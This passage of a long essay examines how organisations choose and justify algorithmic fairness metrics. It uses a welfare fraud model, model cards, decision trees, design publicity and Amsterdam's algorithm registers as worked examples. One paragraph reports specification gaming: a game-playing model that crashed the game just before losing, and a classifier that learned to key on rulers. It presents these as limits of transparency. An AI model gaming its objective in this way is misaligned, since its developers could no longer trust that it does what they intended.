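*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version of the paper, extends the criticism to a wider range of formal definitions. In the researchers' example, a college wants both well-prepared students and a diverse class. They prove that enforcing any of several popular definitions would almost always leave the college with less of both than it could have achieved by pursuing those aims directly. They recommend that designers treat an algorithm as a policy and face its trade-offs openly, not that they ignore fairness. This would require the fraud team to defend its figures of £100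 and £400.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error*, Narayanan (2025) goes further and doubts that an algorithm's statistical properties reveal much about what happens to people. He would instead examine the organisation using the algorithm. A claimant may care less about the gap between 6.7% and 3.2% than about whether a check takes two days or two months. Group metrics also miss complaints that involve no comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes being treated as well as others from being treated as one should be. An office that wrongly suspended payments to 6% of honest people in every group would meet the first standard but not the second.

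### Models that make no single decision

A chatbot might draft a letter for one person and explain a diagnosis to another. Its developer cannot say in general what counts as an error or whom it harms, and could argue that parity has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a use for the chatbot.

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, set out what someone would have to specify first. Their framework has three parts: the harm or benefit at stake, the morally arbitrary factors that should make no difference to who receives it, and the morally decisive factors that can justify a difference. A system is fair if

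F(harm | s, d) = F(harm | s′, d)

for any two groups s and s′ defined by arbitrary factors, and for every level d of the decisive factors. F is the distribution of the harm or benefit. In other words, people who are alike in the ways that matter should have the same prospects.

In the fraud example, the harm could be being checked, the arbitrary factor could be ethnicity, and the decisive factor, d, could be whether the claim is fraudulent. The formula then gives equalized odds. If the office decided that nothing could justify checking one group more than another, d would drop out and the formula would give demographic parity. Choosing between the two metrics is therefore partly a decision about which facts justify unequal treatment. With a general-purpose model, the harm, the arbitrary factor and the decisive factor are all undetermined.

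Truong and colleagues applied the framework to three published metrics that are supposed to detect stereotypes in generated text.

| Metric | What it measures | A weakness they identify |
|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | How often a model uses words that set one group apart from a presumed dominant group | It requires someone to decide which group is dominant |
| Counterfactual Sentiment Bias | How far the tone changes when a prompt changes one detail, such as a country or an occupation | The second model that rates the tone may miss patronising praise |
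| Psycholinguistic Norms | The emotional ratings that psychologists gave to the words a model uses | It rates words without their context |

The three metrics produce word frequencies, distances between distributions and weighted averages, so a developer has no obvious way to compare or combine their results. None has a threshold for an acceptable score. All three also assume that no decisive factors justify treating groups differently, which is doubtful for occupations. A story about a janitor's day may be gloomier than one about an office worker's because of real differences in pay and hours, and a metric that counts this as bias could penalise accuracy.

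How much a result matters also depends on what the system is used for. Truong and colleagues suggest that stereotyped physical descriptions could be a serious problem in a creative writing assistant for young people but a lower priority in health care, where equal treatment of patients matters more.

This is a conceptual analysis of three metrics, so it can't show how often such metrics mislead developers in practice. It does give developers a respectable reason not to publish a single fairness score for a chatbot, but they usually have some idea of how people use their models and can test the common uses separately. Truong and colleagues themselves recommend that designers choose which harms to measure by how common and severe they are, consult the people affected, and document their assumptions.

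### How much silence this view explains

The arguments above may justify omitting a fairness metric in many cases, but they may not be why most developers omit one. If many developers had rejected metrics for these reasons, some of them should say so. The studies of practitioners offer little sign of this. Some of Holstein's interviewees had looked for a metric and not found one, and some of Boufaied's confused fairness with accuracy. LinkedIn comes closest to giving such reasons, but it did choose a metric and published its choice.

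### Why leaving out a metric is also a choice

A critic can accept all of this and still insist that the fraud team has made a decision about fairness. Any model in use distributes its errors among people in some way, and the team could have built or adjusted this one so that the errors fell differently. The difference matters to those people, so the decision to use this version is value-laden, whether or not anyone thought about metrics. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) take a similar view in *Transparency as design publicity*, writing that designers make normative choices both when they invoke moral standards and when they ignore them. They argue that every algorithm pursues a goal someone thinks worthwhile. They also add a quotation about data scientists who set out to remove discrimination, but it supports only the claim about designers who invoke moral standards.

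It is hard to dispute that an imperfect model distributes errors when someone acts on its output. This doesn't apply to research models that nobody uses, which would exempt most projects on Hugging Face. For a chatbot, "errors" has to include harms such as stereotypes and worse answers for some users, which have a distribution even if it is unknown.

It is less certain whether the team had alternatives. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that designers often have little room to change a group's distribution of risk, because policy fixes the outcome and the threshold while the available data limit the predictors. But a threshold set by policy is still someone's choice. If the office raised it from 25% to 30%, fewer honest people would face checks and more fraud would go undetected, and the change could affect A and B differently. The office could also collect better data, speed up its checks or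 stop using the model. Perhaps none of these would be an improvement, but that conclusion would need reasons.

The difference doesn't always matter to people. Nobody is worse off in Hedden's rooms unless prizes depend on the coins, and a small gap in how well an app recommends films may be too trivial to discuss. But it matters when a needless fraud check stops someone's rent money. The difference does matter in the lending, hiring, policing and welfare systems that prompted the debate, and developers in other fields can often judge fairly quickly whether it matters in theirs.

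### Responsibility for options nobody examined

The hardest question is whether a team can be responsible for alternatives it never considered. We ordinarily say that people chose one thing over another only if they had both in mind. A beginner who has never heard of false positive rates did not choose to let them differ, so anyone who says "omission is a choice" seems to be accusing the beginner of something they didn't do.

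The argument doesn't depend on the accusation, though. A decision can be value-laden because of its effects, while blame depends on what the person knew or should have known. We hold landlords responsible for faulty boilers they never inspected, because inspection is cheap, the danger is well known and checking is part of their job. The fraud team's case is similar. The COMPAS dispute made unequal error rates widely known in 2016, and free toolkits can compute them. If the office has the necessary data, the team has a weak excuse for never checking its error rates.

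Developers' responsibility needs a limit, because there are endless possible models and, as Smola and Smola proved, some criterion will fail whenever the groups' data differ. It could reasonably extend to the alternatives that standard tools display, those that affected people have complained about, and those that would plainly change who suffers a serious harm, but not to obscure metrics that journals have only just published.

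The responsibility doesn't always belong to the developer either. Hedden notes that private companies often sell algorithms to public bodies and can't control how those bodies use the predictions. A vendor may know the error rates and the public body may know how long a check takes, without either knowing both. A manager who gives a beginner three weeks and no training is also more to blame than the beginner.

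Even if every premise holds, it follows only that someone owes the claimants a reason, and that reason need not include a fairness metric. Hedden, Corbett-Davies and Goel can all accept that leaving out a metric is a value-laden decision and still maintain that it is often the right decision.

### Writing down a reason for using no metric

A sound reason for omitting a metric can be published like any other. If the fraud team used a single threshold, its statement might read:

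"We check every claim with an estimated fraud risk of 25% or more, because a check costs about a quarter of what catching a fraud is worth. We decided against equal false positive rates, which would have meant checking people in group B at a lower estimated risk than people in group A. As a result, honest claimants in A face a check about twice as often as those in B. Random audits suggest that our risk estimates are equally accurate for both groups. We will reconsider if later audits disagree or if checks start to take longer."

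In the statement, the team names the metric it rejected and the standard it used instead, admits who is worse off as a result, and describes the evidence that would change its mind. The team also compares false positive rates, because a team can measure a disparity without agreeing to eliminate it.

The developer of a general-purpose model would need a different statement. The developer could list the uses it tested and the harms it looked for, explain why it chose those, and tell customers what they must measure before using the model to make decisions about people. For a film recommender, a sentence on why the stakes are low might be enough.

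None of this should take long for a team that has followed the reasoning, because to justify a single threshold the fraud team must already have estimated the cost of a check, the value of catching a fraud and the accuracy of its scores in each group. If it can't supply those figures, it hasn't yet shown that its single threshold treats the two groups alike.

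## Proposals to publish the values behind a metric

The fraud team stated its standard, the metric it rejected and the people its choice disadvantages. Developers rarely publish anything similar, but researchers have proposed several formats for it since 2018. A model card needs only a few lines about metrics, while the most demanding proposal covers everything that happens to a claimant, including what officials do with the model's output. Under all the proposals, developers would still choose their own metric but would disclose some of their reasoning.

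### Reasons on a model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed model cards mainly so that developers would report test results separately for each group and for combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, they describe a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired only white women as secretaries and only Black men for factory jobs, so Black women could get neither job. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people.

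Under the template, developers should also explain why they chose the groups they report on and why they selected their performance measures "over other measures of model performance". For a classifier, Mitchell and colleagues recommend listing four error rates and explaining which ones had priority during development. They point out that people can reasonably disagree about these priorities. The operators of a surveillance system may want it to miss as few targets as possible, while the people under surveillance may care more about false alarms.

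Full answers to these questions would do much to justify a fairness metric, but the template has no place to state how large a gap between groups the developer will tolerate, or who made that decision. A separate ethics section covers possible harms and who might suffer them, but developers don't have to connect those harms to the metric.

The two sample cards illustrate the problem. One is for a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its developers report four error rates and explain that together these cover the possible errors of a yes-or-no classifier and correspond to published definitions of fairness. This justifies reporting all four rates, but it doesn't establish which definitions the model should satisfy. The model's "smiling" labels are wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, and readers can't tell from the card whether the developers found this acceptable.

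The other card is for a model that detects toxic comments. Its developers list five values, including inclusivity and privacy, and explain that they ignore users' comment history to protect privacy. They describe their metric, a version of the AUC, but don't explain why they preferred it or how it serves inclusivity.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a model card's reliability depends on the people who write it. Few developers on Hugging Face fill in even the general section on risks, so a better prompt about metrics would probably change little by itself.

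### Decision trees that leave a trail

Ruf and Detyniecki, who work for the insurer AXA, built a decision tree for choosing a fairness metric, called the Fairness Compass, and described it in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021). In the online version, a team can highlight its path through the tree and attach its reasons to each answer. In *Explaining How Your AI System is Fair* (2021), they argued that a team that picks its metric with a decision tree can show users the answers that led to it.

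The welfare office's fraud team might take the following path.

| Question | Team's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does a law or policy require equal representation of the groups? | No | Metrics other than demographic parity remain possible |
| Do base rates differ, and should the metric reflect this? | Yes, random audits suggest that the difference is real | Demographic parity drops out |
| Is there a reliable record of true outcomes? | Yes, from investigations and audits | Metrics that use true outcomes remain |
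| Does fairness depend more on precision (PPV) or recall (TPR)? | Precision, because a check harms the claimant | The metric should compare PPVs |
| Does the model produce a score or a yes-or-no decision? | A yes-or-no flag | Predictive parity, or a stricter version that also covers unflagged claims |

The original fraud model satisfies predictive parity exactly, so the team could publish this path to justify it. A claimant could then dispute a particular answer instead of objecting to the model in general. For example, a claimant might reject the answer about base rates because they think investigators have concentrated on group A, or because they accept the difference as real but attribute it to past injustice that the office should help to correct. Either objection would lead to demographic parity, which the model fails.

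The question about precision and recall is less satisfactory. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest that precision often matters more when a positive prediction leads to punishment, but all the metrics that compare false positive rates are on the recall branch. A team worried mainly about honest claimants would probably follow this rule of thumb, answer "precision", and never reach the metric that measures how often honest claimants face a check.

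Ruf and Detyniecki's explanation of calibration has a similar problem. They write that calibration would give men and women equal chances of having a legitimate claim investigated. This is true in their example, where men and women commit fraud at the same rate, but it is generally false where the rates differ, so a welfare office that copied the explanation could mislead its claimants.

The flowchart by Barr and colleagues has twelve criteria, including whether the data are biased, whether the law requires equity and whether the threshold is fixed. For software that screens CVs, it leads almost immediately to demographic parity because most jurisdictions have equity requirements for hiring. The path for predicting reoffending is longer. Unequal base rates lead to a recommendation to use risk scores instead of yes-or-no predictions, and an emphasis on recall then leads to comparing each group's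 AUC.

The two trees can lead to different metrics for the same case. Because a high-risk score can keep someone in prison, the rule of thumb in the Fairness Compass would favour precision for predicting reoffending. Barr and colleagues favour recall because wrong classifications harm society, but this is true of both false positives and false negatives. A team could therefore follow either tree conscientiously and still need to explain to critics why it chose that one. Barr and colleagues warn that their flowchart may be too prescriptive in some cases and that it draws mostly on Western literature. Ruf and Detyniecki present their fraud example as a thought experiment that other people might answer differently.

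Later tools build on the same idea. *FairCompass* (2023) combines the tree with software that searches for subgroups a model treats badly. The Alan Turing Institute workbook *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) has teams record their fairness criteria in a "Fairness Position Statement". Both could make reasoning easier to find, but even a complete record of a team's path through the tree shows only how the team chose its metric, not how well the finished model performs.

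### Design publicity

Loi and colleagues would require both the reasoning and the results. They developed design publicity partly because they think explanations of individual decisions leave out what the public most needs to know. An office might tell a claimant that the model would not have flagged her if she had lived at a different address. She would still not know whether an address is an acceptable reason to investigate anyone, or how often the model is wrong about people like her. Such explanations can also mislead. If a model uses ethnicity to equalize error rates, a claimant who learns that her ethnicity affected the result may suspect discrimination, even though ethnicity was included to prevent it.

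Value transparency, one of the four parts of design publicity, means publishing the system's goal, the moral limits on pursuing it, and why and for whom the goal is worthwhile. The people who built the system and those who use it should have the same goal for it. If a company designed the fraud model to save money but the office says it uses the model to protect honest claimants, nobody has properly explained why it is in use.

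Translation transparency means publishing how the developer turned those aims into something a computer can measure. There is usually more than one way to do this. An airline that wants to predict which customers it is losing could count as lost every customer who brought in no revenue for a year, or exclude those who still flew on free promotional tickets. "Fairness" is even more ambiguous, so the developer has to declare which definition it adopted.

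Performance transparency covers how the developer tested the system, on what data, and how well it met each aim. A hospital in Japan, for example, should be able to find out that the test data came from Brazil. Consistency transparency means showing that the organisation applies the same rule to everyone and announces any changes to it.

Loi and colleagues illustrate these requirements with a football stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The stated values are security, reliability, fairness and little disruption to spectators. In translating these values, the vendor treats admitting a terrorist and turning away an innocent fan as equally bad, so it trains the system to make as few total errors as possible. It defines fairness as equal false positive and false negative rates across race and gender groups. It then publishes the system's accuracy and those error rates,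 along with details of the training photographs.

The example shows why the translation needs to be public. If one spectator in 50,000 is a terrorist, a system that lets everybody in is right 99.998% of the time. It also treats every race and gender equally, because it never stops anyone. A system could score very well on both published measures and still be worthless. Security experts could see the mistake immediately if the vendor disclosed that it gave admitting a terrorist the same weight as stopping an innocent person, but they could not see it from the accuracy and fairness scores alone.

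Loi and colleagues are less clear about how strong a reason the developer must give. At one point they require the developer to declare the fairness definition and, "if possible", justify it. Later they argue that the system's decisions are not even provisionally justified without a declared translation and some reason to accept it. The stronger requirement fits their purpose better, because a declaration alone would give the public no argument to assess. They don't expect the reasons to persuade everyone, but publishing them exposes the people responsible to criticism and allows later revision.

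### How a justified rule can justify a mistake

Even a well-designed fraud model will flag some honest people. Loi and colleagues argue that these decisions can be justified too, drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Perfect prediction is impossible. Some information doesn't exist, some would be too expensive or intrusive to collect, and some outcomes depend on choices people haven't yet made.
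2. The justice of a decision therefore can't depend on whether the prediction turns out to be right.
3. Rawls faced a similar problem with the distribution of income and other goods, which depends on countless free choices. He judged institutions by their general tendencies, such as how well they serve the worst off, and held that whatever results from just institutions is just, provided that officials apply the rules impartially.
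4. An algorithm resembles an institution. Its design goals play the role of principles of justice, and its measured performance shows how far it meets them.
5. If the goals are justified, the algorithm achieves them to a justifiable degree, and the organisation applies it consistently, then every resulting decision is procedurally just, including the wrong ones.

The last step requires consistency. Loi and colleagues imagine a hospital that allocates scarce life-saving treatment by lottery. If an administrator recognises the head physician's son and gives him the treatment without a draw, the lottery no longer justifies anyone else's result. The same concern applies to frequently retrained models, since two identical claimants could get different answers in different months. In high-stakes decisions, the organisation should announce each change and show that the change considerably improves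 performance. The rule can remain too complex to understand, because technical methods can prove that an organisation applied the same rule throughout.

Under this argument, the claimant can still reject the rule. An honest person in group A can no longer complain merely because she was wrongly flagged, but she can object that the office chose a rule under which honest people in her group face twice as many checks. The choice of metric then becomes one of the main things the office has to defend. Publishing a design goal also doesn't make it just. Rawls's principles are meant to apply regardless of what an institution wants, whereas a developer or its customer chooses an algorithm's goals.

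An appeal can change one person's result and still be consistent if it applies the same standard to better evidence. If every claimant may submit missing bank statements, the office treats everyone alike even though some people's results change. The exception for the physician's son is different because it depends on who he is, and nobody else could ask for it.

### Publishing how the whole decision works

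Value-based transparency extends design publicity beyond the algorithm. Its defenders object that both model cards and design publicity focus on the accuracy and fairness of a model's output and largely ignore how people use that output. They propose three requirements: publishing information about the whole decision process, showing how it affects people, and explaining whether those people have a chance to be heard.

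The first requirement matters because officials can make a model's disparities larger or smaller. The original fraud model wrongly flags 600 honest claimants in group A and 300 in group B. Suppose caseworkers review the flags before anyone faces a check, and clear 20% of these honest claimants in A but 50% in B. The office then checks 480 of the 9,000 honest claimants in A (5.3%) and 150 of the 9,500 in B (1.6%). The gap grows from about two to one in the model to more than three to one in practice, and an accurate model card would not show the increase.

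The requirement about being heard rests on psychological research into courts and other authorities. Even when they lose, people judge a procedure partly by whether they could put their side and whether the officials seemed to care about their needs. An experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019) found something similar for an algorithm that divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the result did, even though 80% of the groups left it as it was. The experiment doesn't settle whether participants valued being heard for its own sake or found through discussion that they couldn't improve on the result, and people can feel fairly treated even when they are not.

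In practice, an organisation would follow each of its values through several steps. For a fraud system, two of them might look like this.

| Step | Fairness | Contestability |
|---|---|---|
| Say what the value means here | Wrong accusations fall equally on all groups | People can correct a wrong accusation with little harm to themselves |
| Choose measures | False positive rates by group, for the model and for officials' final decisions | How accessible appeals are, how many errors the office puts right, and how much damage the accused suffer |
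| Publish results | Scores, and whether they hold up over time | Scores, and whether they hold up over time |
| Explain conflicts | Why the office accepted some wrong accusations in order to catch more fraud | Why appeals may delay action against actual fraudsters |

The proposal requires much more than a fairness metric, and some of the measures are hard to interpret. A small number of corrected errors could mean that the welfare office rarely makes mistakes or that claimants don't know how to appeal. An organisation could also leave out a value that its system serves badly. Defenders reply that journalists and auditors can spot the gap if the organisation publishes its list. They also accept that private companies may only need to meet a lower standard than public bodies, because someone rejected by one bank can try another, but a claimant has only one welfare office.

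Design publicity doesn't rule out any of this. Loi and colleagues include privacy among the values a developer might disclose, and they want to know whether a system works in its actual setting. The difference is mainly in emphasis, which matters in a template because busy developers tend to fill in only the boxes provided. In the stadium example, the vendor could meet every published requirement without mentioning what happens to an innocent fan at the gate.

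### Amsterdam's holiday rentals

An organisation can publish a lot without meeting these requirements, as Amsterdam did with its system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. Residents may rent their homes to tourists for at most 30 nights a year, to at most four people at a time. When a neighbour or a rental platform reports a suspected breach, the city's model estimates how likely a breach is, so that inspectors know which reports to investigate first.

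According to the city's public register in April 2024, the developers had limited the model's complexity to stop it from fitting its training data too closely. Staff could see which factors had raised or lowered each estimate and were trained not to trust the model too much. The city acknowledged that the model might still disadvantage some groups and said it would investigate this with IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit.

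Defenders of value-based transparency credit the city with describing human oversight, but object that it listed precautions without reporting results. Its description of performance could apply equally to a model that was right 60% or 99% of the time. Naming a toolkit also reveals little about fairness, because the toolkit contains dozens of conflicting metrics. The choice of metric can have serious effects. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues (2018), lending to two groups at equal rates could leave the poorer group worse off, because more of its members took loans they couldn't repay.

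The version in the Dutch national Algorithm Register, *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals*, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use and contains no accuracy or fairness figures. The fields for "Considerations" and "Impact assessment" are empty, although the entry links to a further document about impacts. The section on human involvement is much fuller and describes how inspectors do preliminary research, visit the property and discuss the file before anyone reaches a decision. But the entry does not tell residents how to answer a suspicion, and it lacks the earlier passage about investigating bias.

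The city still disclosed far more than most organisations do, and an investigator could use the entry to ask for the missing results. Critics say the first city registers, in Helsinki and Amsterdam, covered mostly uncontroversial uses of AI. However good the template is, the public can't use a register to examine a system that the city leaves out.

### What designers intended and what a system does

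A team can explain all its reasons and still not tell people how a system will affect them. Some philosophers of science therefore distinguish between two kinds of value transparency. Retrospective transparency means disclosing the values that motivated or influenced a decision. Prospective transparency means explaining how the resulting system is likely to affect things people care about, and which values would justify using it.

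A team's motives can differ from its model's effects, even when the team is sincere about them. The fraud team might choose predictive parity because it wants to protect honest claimants, yet its model might still check honest people in group A twice as often as those in group B. The motives would be useful evidence about the team, but a claimant in group A has more reason to care about the checks.

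Retrospective transparency works best for problem formulation, the step where developers turn a vague goal into a task for a computer. Suppose a company wants a model to find good job applicants. It could train the model on managers' ratings of teamwork, which may be unreliable or prejudiced, or on sales figures, which are easy to measure but leave out much of what makes a good colleague. The developers know which measure they chose and can usually explain why and what they gave up. If they disclose that they defined good applicants as those who would sell a lot, critics will quickly see whom the model might overlook.

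Publishing the values behind a metric works less well for inductive risk, the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from incomplete evidence. Developers can disclose how they weighed false positives against false negatives and which fairness metric they used to compare groups. But they calculate error rates and fairness metrics from recorded outcomes, so disclosing these choices may not reveal a problem with the outcomes themselves. The developers of the American health model could have fully explained their weighting without knowing that the cost of care understated the needs of Black patients.

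Specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the task as its developers wrote it but not as they meant it, is harder still to address by publishing values. The developers never chose the model's solution, so they have no values behind it to disclose. One model for classifying skin lesions learned that malignant lesions were more likely to appear next to a ruler in the training photographs. Another, trained to play a computer game, found a way to crash the game just before losing.

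Something similar could happen to the fraud model if investigators used to scan a claimant's paper documents only after becoming suspicious. The model might learn to associate scanned documents with fraud, and later flag elderly people who apply on paper. No record of the team's reasoning would mention this burden on the elderly, because nobody decided to impose it.

Prospective transparency could reveal such an effect only if the organisation knows about it, and a capable model may cause harm in ways that are hard to trace or explain. This limits every proposal, even the most demanding.

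### What the proposals would have to add

This criticism applies most to decision trees, because a team can complete one before training a model. They are still useful for recording how the team formulated the problem. Model cards include results by group, so they are partly prospective, but those results come from test data and usually cover only the model's output.

Design publicity fares better because it combines reasons with performance. It would need to add results from actual use, checked where possible against outcomes that the system's records might have missed. The welfare office, for example, would need to audit a random sample of unflagged claims. Value-based transparency is the strongest of the proposals here because it already covers officials' decisions and performance over time. But its measures come from the organisation's own list of values, so it could miss the elderly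 claimants in the fraud example if nobody thought to compare age groups. The organisation would also need to search for unexpected patterns, record complaints, and update its account with what it finds.

Another Amsterdam system shows why results from use matter. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city had been trying since 2021 to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud. It found bias in testing and revised the model, but some biases, including one against women, remained in a real-world pilot, and the city scrapped it. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports says the city had mainly tested whether the model was equally good at finding "investigation-worthy" people in different groups, such as men and women. The city also admitted that its staff's labels for who was investigation-worthy were open to subjective interpretation. A record of the design choices and early tests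 would have been informative but could not have replaced the pilot.

Organisations would also have to write for particular readers. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, argue that information makes a system morally transparent to an audience only if that audience can find the information, understand it and use it to judge how the system affects relevant values. An auditor may need false positive rates with margins of error. A claimant may need to know that about one in 15 honest people in her group faces a check, how long the check lasts and how to challenge it. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021), a workbook on AI-assisted recruitment, includes a "fairness explanation" for people in the claimant's position, which should help them understand whether an organisation has treated them equitably.

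These additions would cost more to produce than a paragraph about motives, and companies would probably resist them more, because publishing results from use carries more legal risk than stating good intentions.

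## What a complete record of a metric choice would contain

An organisation could follow any of these proposals and still leave out something a critic of its fairness metric would need. A complete record has ten entries, most a sentence or two long.

Suppose the welfare office is considering a stricter threshold for group A, which would flag only the more suspicious claims in that group and change nothing in group B. The table lists the figure for A first, then the figure for B.

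| | Original model | Stricter threshold for A |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants flagged | 600 / 300 | 284 / 300 |
| Frauds caught | 600 / 300 | 450 / 300 |
| False positive rate | 6.7% / 3.2% | 3.2% / 3.2% |
| True positive rate | 60% / 60% | 45% / 60% |
| PPV | 50% / 50% | 61% / 50% |
| Flag rate | 12% / 6% | 7.3% / 6% |

The stricter threshold would spare 316 honest people in A a needless check and miss 150 more frauds. The earlier version with fewer flags in A missed 316 more frauds to reach the same false positive rates, because it kept half the flags correct and so lost one correct flag for each false one it removed. A stricter threshold loses fewer frauds because it removes the weakest flags first.

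If the office adopted the stricter threshold, its record might look like this.

| Entry | What the office writes |
|---|---|
| Decision and who bears it | The model selects claims for a fraud check, which suspends payments for several weeks. Honest claimants bear the cost of wrong flags, and taxpayers bear the cost of missed fraud. |
| Outcome and known defects | Fraud that investigators confirm, either after a flag or in a random audit of 1,000 unflagged claims per group. Past investigations concentrated on A, and investigators disagree about borderline cases. |
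| Groups compared and left out | A and B. We left out a third group of 800 people, which is too small to test against our tolerance, and disability, on which we hold no data. |
| Metric and formula | The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), in A minus the rate in B, over one year of claims. |
| Moral premise | Innocent people should run an equal risk of a check. |
| Results under rejected metrics | Flags are correct more often in A (61% against 50%). We flag 7.3% of A and 6% of B. We catch 45% of the fraud in A and 60% in B. |
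| Tolerance and uncertainty | A gap of up to 1 percentage point, or about 90 extra needless checks a year in A. The measured gap is 0.0 points, give or take 0.5. |
| Cost accepted | 150 more undetected frauds a year. Claimants in B face a check at a lower estimated risk than claimants in A. |
| Who decided | The head of the office, on 3 March, on the data team's advice. The head of investigations disagreed. |
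| What triggers a review | A gap above 1 point, longer suspensions, a new version of the model or its software, or evidence that investigators judge the groups differently. |

### What the office is measuring

If the office doesn't record what a check does to people, nobody can judge which of the model's errors matters most. Even a decision that sounds favourable can do harm. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that selects cancer patients for a new drug. Over the next year, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life. A treated patient loses nothing if the drug causes no serious side effects, and 0.8 years if it does. Treatment therefore helps on average only when the chance of avoiding serious side effects is above 50%.

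In the example, minority patients are more likely to suffer side effects, so the hospital treats fewer of them. To achieve demographic parity, it would have to treat minority patients whose chance of benefiting is below 50%, which would leave those patients worse off on average. Without a record of how the treatment affects the people who receive it, the metric would look suitable.

The entry on the outcome matters because every error rate depends on it. Ruf and Detyniecki contrast a tumour, which a laboratory can test, with reoffending, which the police may never discover. Fraud falls between the two. Truong and colleagues cite measures of toxic language that ignored dialect and so flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content.

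A useful entry also gives the likely direction of an error. If investigators had recorded 60 honest mistakes in A as fraud, the original model would have wrongly flagged 660 people there instead of 600, and its false positive rate would be 7.3%. A reader who knows only that the data "may contain bias" can't tell whether the true gap is larger or smaller than the published one.

The record should define each group it names. American mortgage records have a "joint" category for applications from two people who differ in race, ethnicity or sex. Zhang and Chu (2026) point out in *Same Model, Different People* that this category describes an application, not a person. The welfare office would face the same difficulty with couples who claim together. It should record whether it counted them and explain why it left out any group, because missing data and a group that is too small call for different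 remedies.

A complete record would include the metric's formula, because different fairness metrics often share a name. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that some authors use "predictive parity" to mean equal PPVs, while others also require that the absence of a flag be equally reliable in each group. The original fraud model meets the first definition exactly but fails the second, because 95.5% of unflagged claimants in group A are honest, compared with 97.9% in group B.

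### The moral premise behind each metric

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck and Heitz, 2020) argues that people who propose a fairness metric usually defend its mathematical properties but rarely explain its moral assumptions. Critics of algorithms also often leave their moral assumptions unexplained. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) objects that a well-known accusation that a parole algorithm was biased came with no clear argument for why unequal error rates amount to discrimination.

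Baumann and colleagues offer a way to find the missing premise by asking how much a decision benefits or harms people, which groups to compare, which people within those groups have an equal moral claim, and what distribution among them would be just. The common metrics correspond to different answers to these questions.

| Premise | Metric it supports | Who has an equal claim | What it assumes about a check |
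|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent people should run equal risk of a check | Equal false positive rates | Honest claimants | It harms honest people in both groups equally |
| A flag should mean the same for everyone | Predictive parity | Flagged claimants | It affects honest and fraudulent people differently, but in the same way in each group |
| Checks should fall evenly on groups | Demographic parity | All claimants | It is equally bad for honest and fraudulent people |

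The link between premise and metric is simple arithmetic. If a needless check does an amount of harm h, the average harm to an honest person in a group is

h × FPR.

Equal average harm therefore means equal false positive rates only if h is the same in both groups. If people in A have fewer savings and a check hurts them twice as much, equal harm would require a false positive rate in A of about 1.6%, half the rate in B. An office that has recorded only "false positive rate parity", and not the premise behind it, would miss this and consider equal rates sufficient.

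Predictive parity compares only flagged people, whose average undeserved harm is h × (1 − PPV). The office could double the number of flags in A without changing this figure, as long as half of them were still correct. Under demographic parity, the average harm is h times the flag rate, and a check on a fraudster counts as much as a check on an honest person. Some people will find that absurd, but it makes more sense if the office can't tell who is honest, or if frequent checks humiliate a whole community.

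*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) derives similar premises from theories of equal opportunity. These theories separate what people can fairly be held responsible for, such as their effort, from circumstances such as race or family background. In one of the paper's examples, two women, Alice and Anna, have five and three years of education, and two men, Ben and Bob, have seven and five. On a view the paper takes from Rawls, Alice and Bob should have equal job prospects because they have equal education. Luck egalitarians, who want to correct for unequal starting points, would compare people with others of their own sex and give equal prospects to Alice and Ben, who each rank first.

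Like the framework of Truong and colleagues, the Rawlsian view leads to equalized odds if people should be held responsible for the recorded outcome, and to demographic parity if nobody deserves a better result than anyone else. The first assumption fails if the records reflect past injustice.

A version of predictive parity that also covers unflagged people fits luck egalitarianism if people should be held responsible for their predicted risk. Heidari and colleagues think holding them responsible can be reasonable. The law, for example, punishes drunk drivers for the risk they create, whether or not they crash. It is harder to hold a claimant responsible for a risk score that depends partly on her address. A defender of predictive parity might therefore prefer to justify it another way, such as by arguing that caseworkers should be able to trust a flag equally whichever group the claimant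 belongs to.

On this view, the impossibility theorems describe a conflict between moral assumptions as well as between formulas. The conflict would remain even with a better algorithm, but the office can record which assumption it rejected.

A premise can also be too simple. Hertweck and Heitz conclude that the causes of differences between groups can't by themselves determine whether demographic parity is right, though many people would say it is right exactly when those differences come from injustice or faulty measurement. One reason may be that, as in the cancer example, unjust causes wouldn't make a harmful treatment beneficial.

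### When equality is the wrong goal

All the metrics in the table require equality, which an office can achieve by making someone worse off, for example by flagging more honest people in B. Philosophers call this objection to equality the levelling-down objection. An office that recorded only the size of the gap would record zero both for this approach and for the stricter threshold for A.

Baumann and colleagues list several alternatives. A maximin rule makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, even if some inequality remains. A prioritarian rule gives that group's interests extra weight, and a sufficiency rule guarantees every group a minimum. Under a sufficiency rule, the office might decide that no group's honest members should face more than a 5% risk of a needless check. The original model exceeds that limit in A but not in B, so flagging more people in B would no longer count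 as a solution.

These rules need limits. An office that adopted a maximin rule for honest claimants would also have to state how much fraud it must catch, because otherwise it could minimise needless checks by checking nobody.

### Tolerance, uncertainty and review

Without a stated tolerance, an office can call any gap small after seeing it. The record should also justify the tolerance, preferably in terms of the number of people affected. In the fraud record, a limit of 1 percentage point allows about 90 extra needless checks among the 9,000 honest claimants in A. A critic can more easily argue about whether 90 needless checks are acceptable than about whether a gap of 0.01 is.

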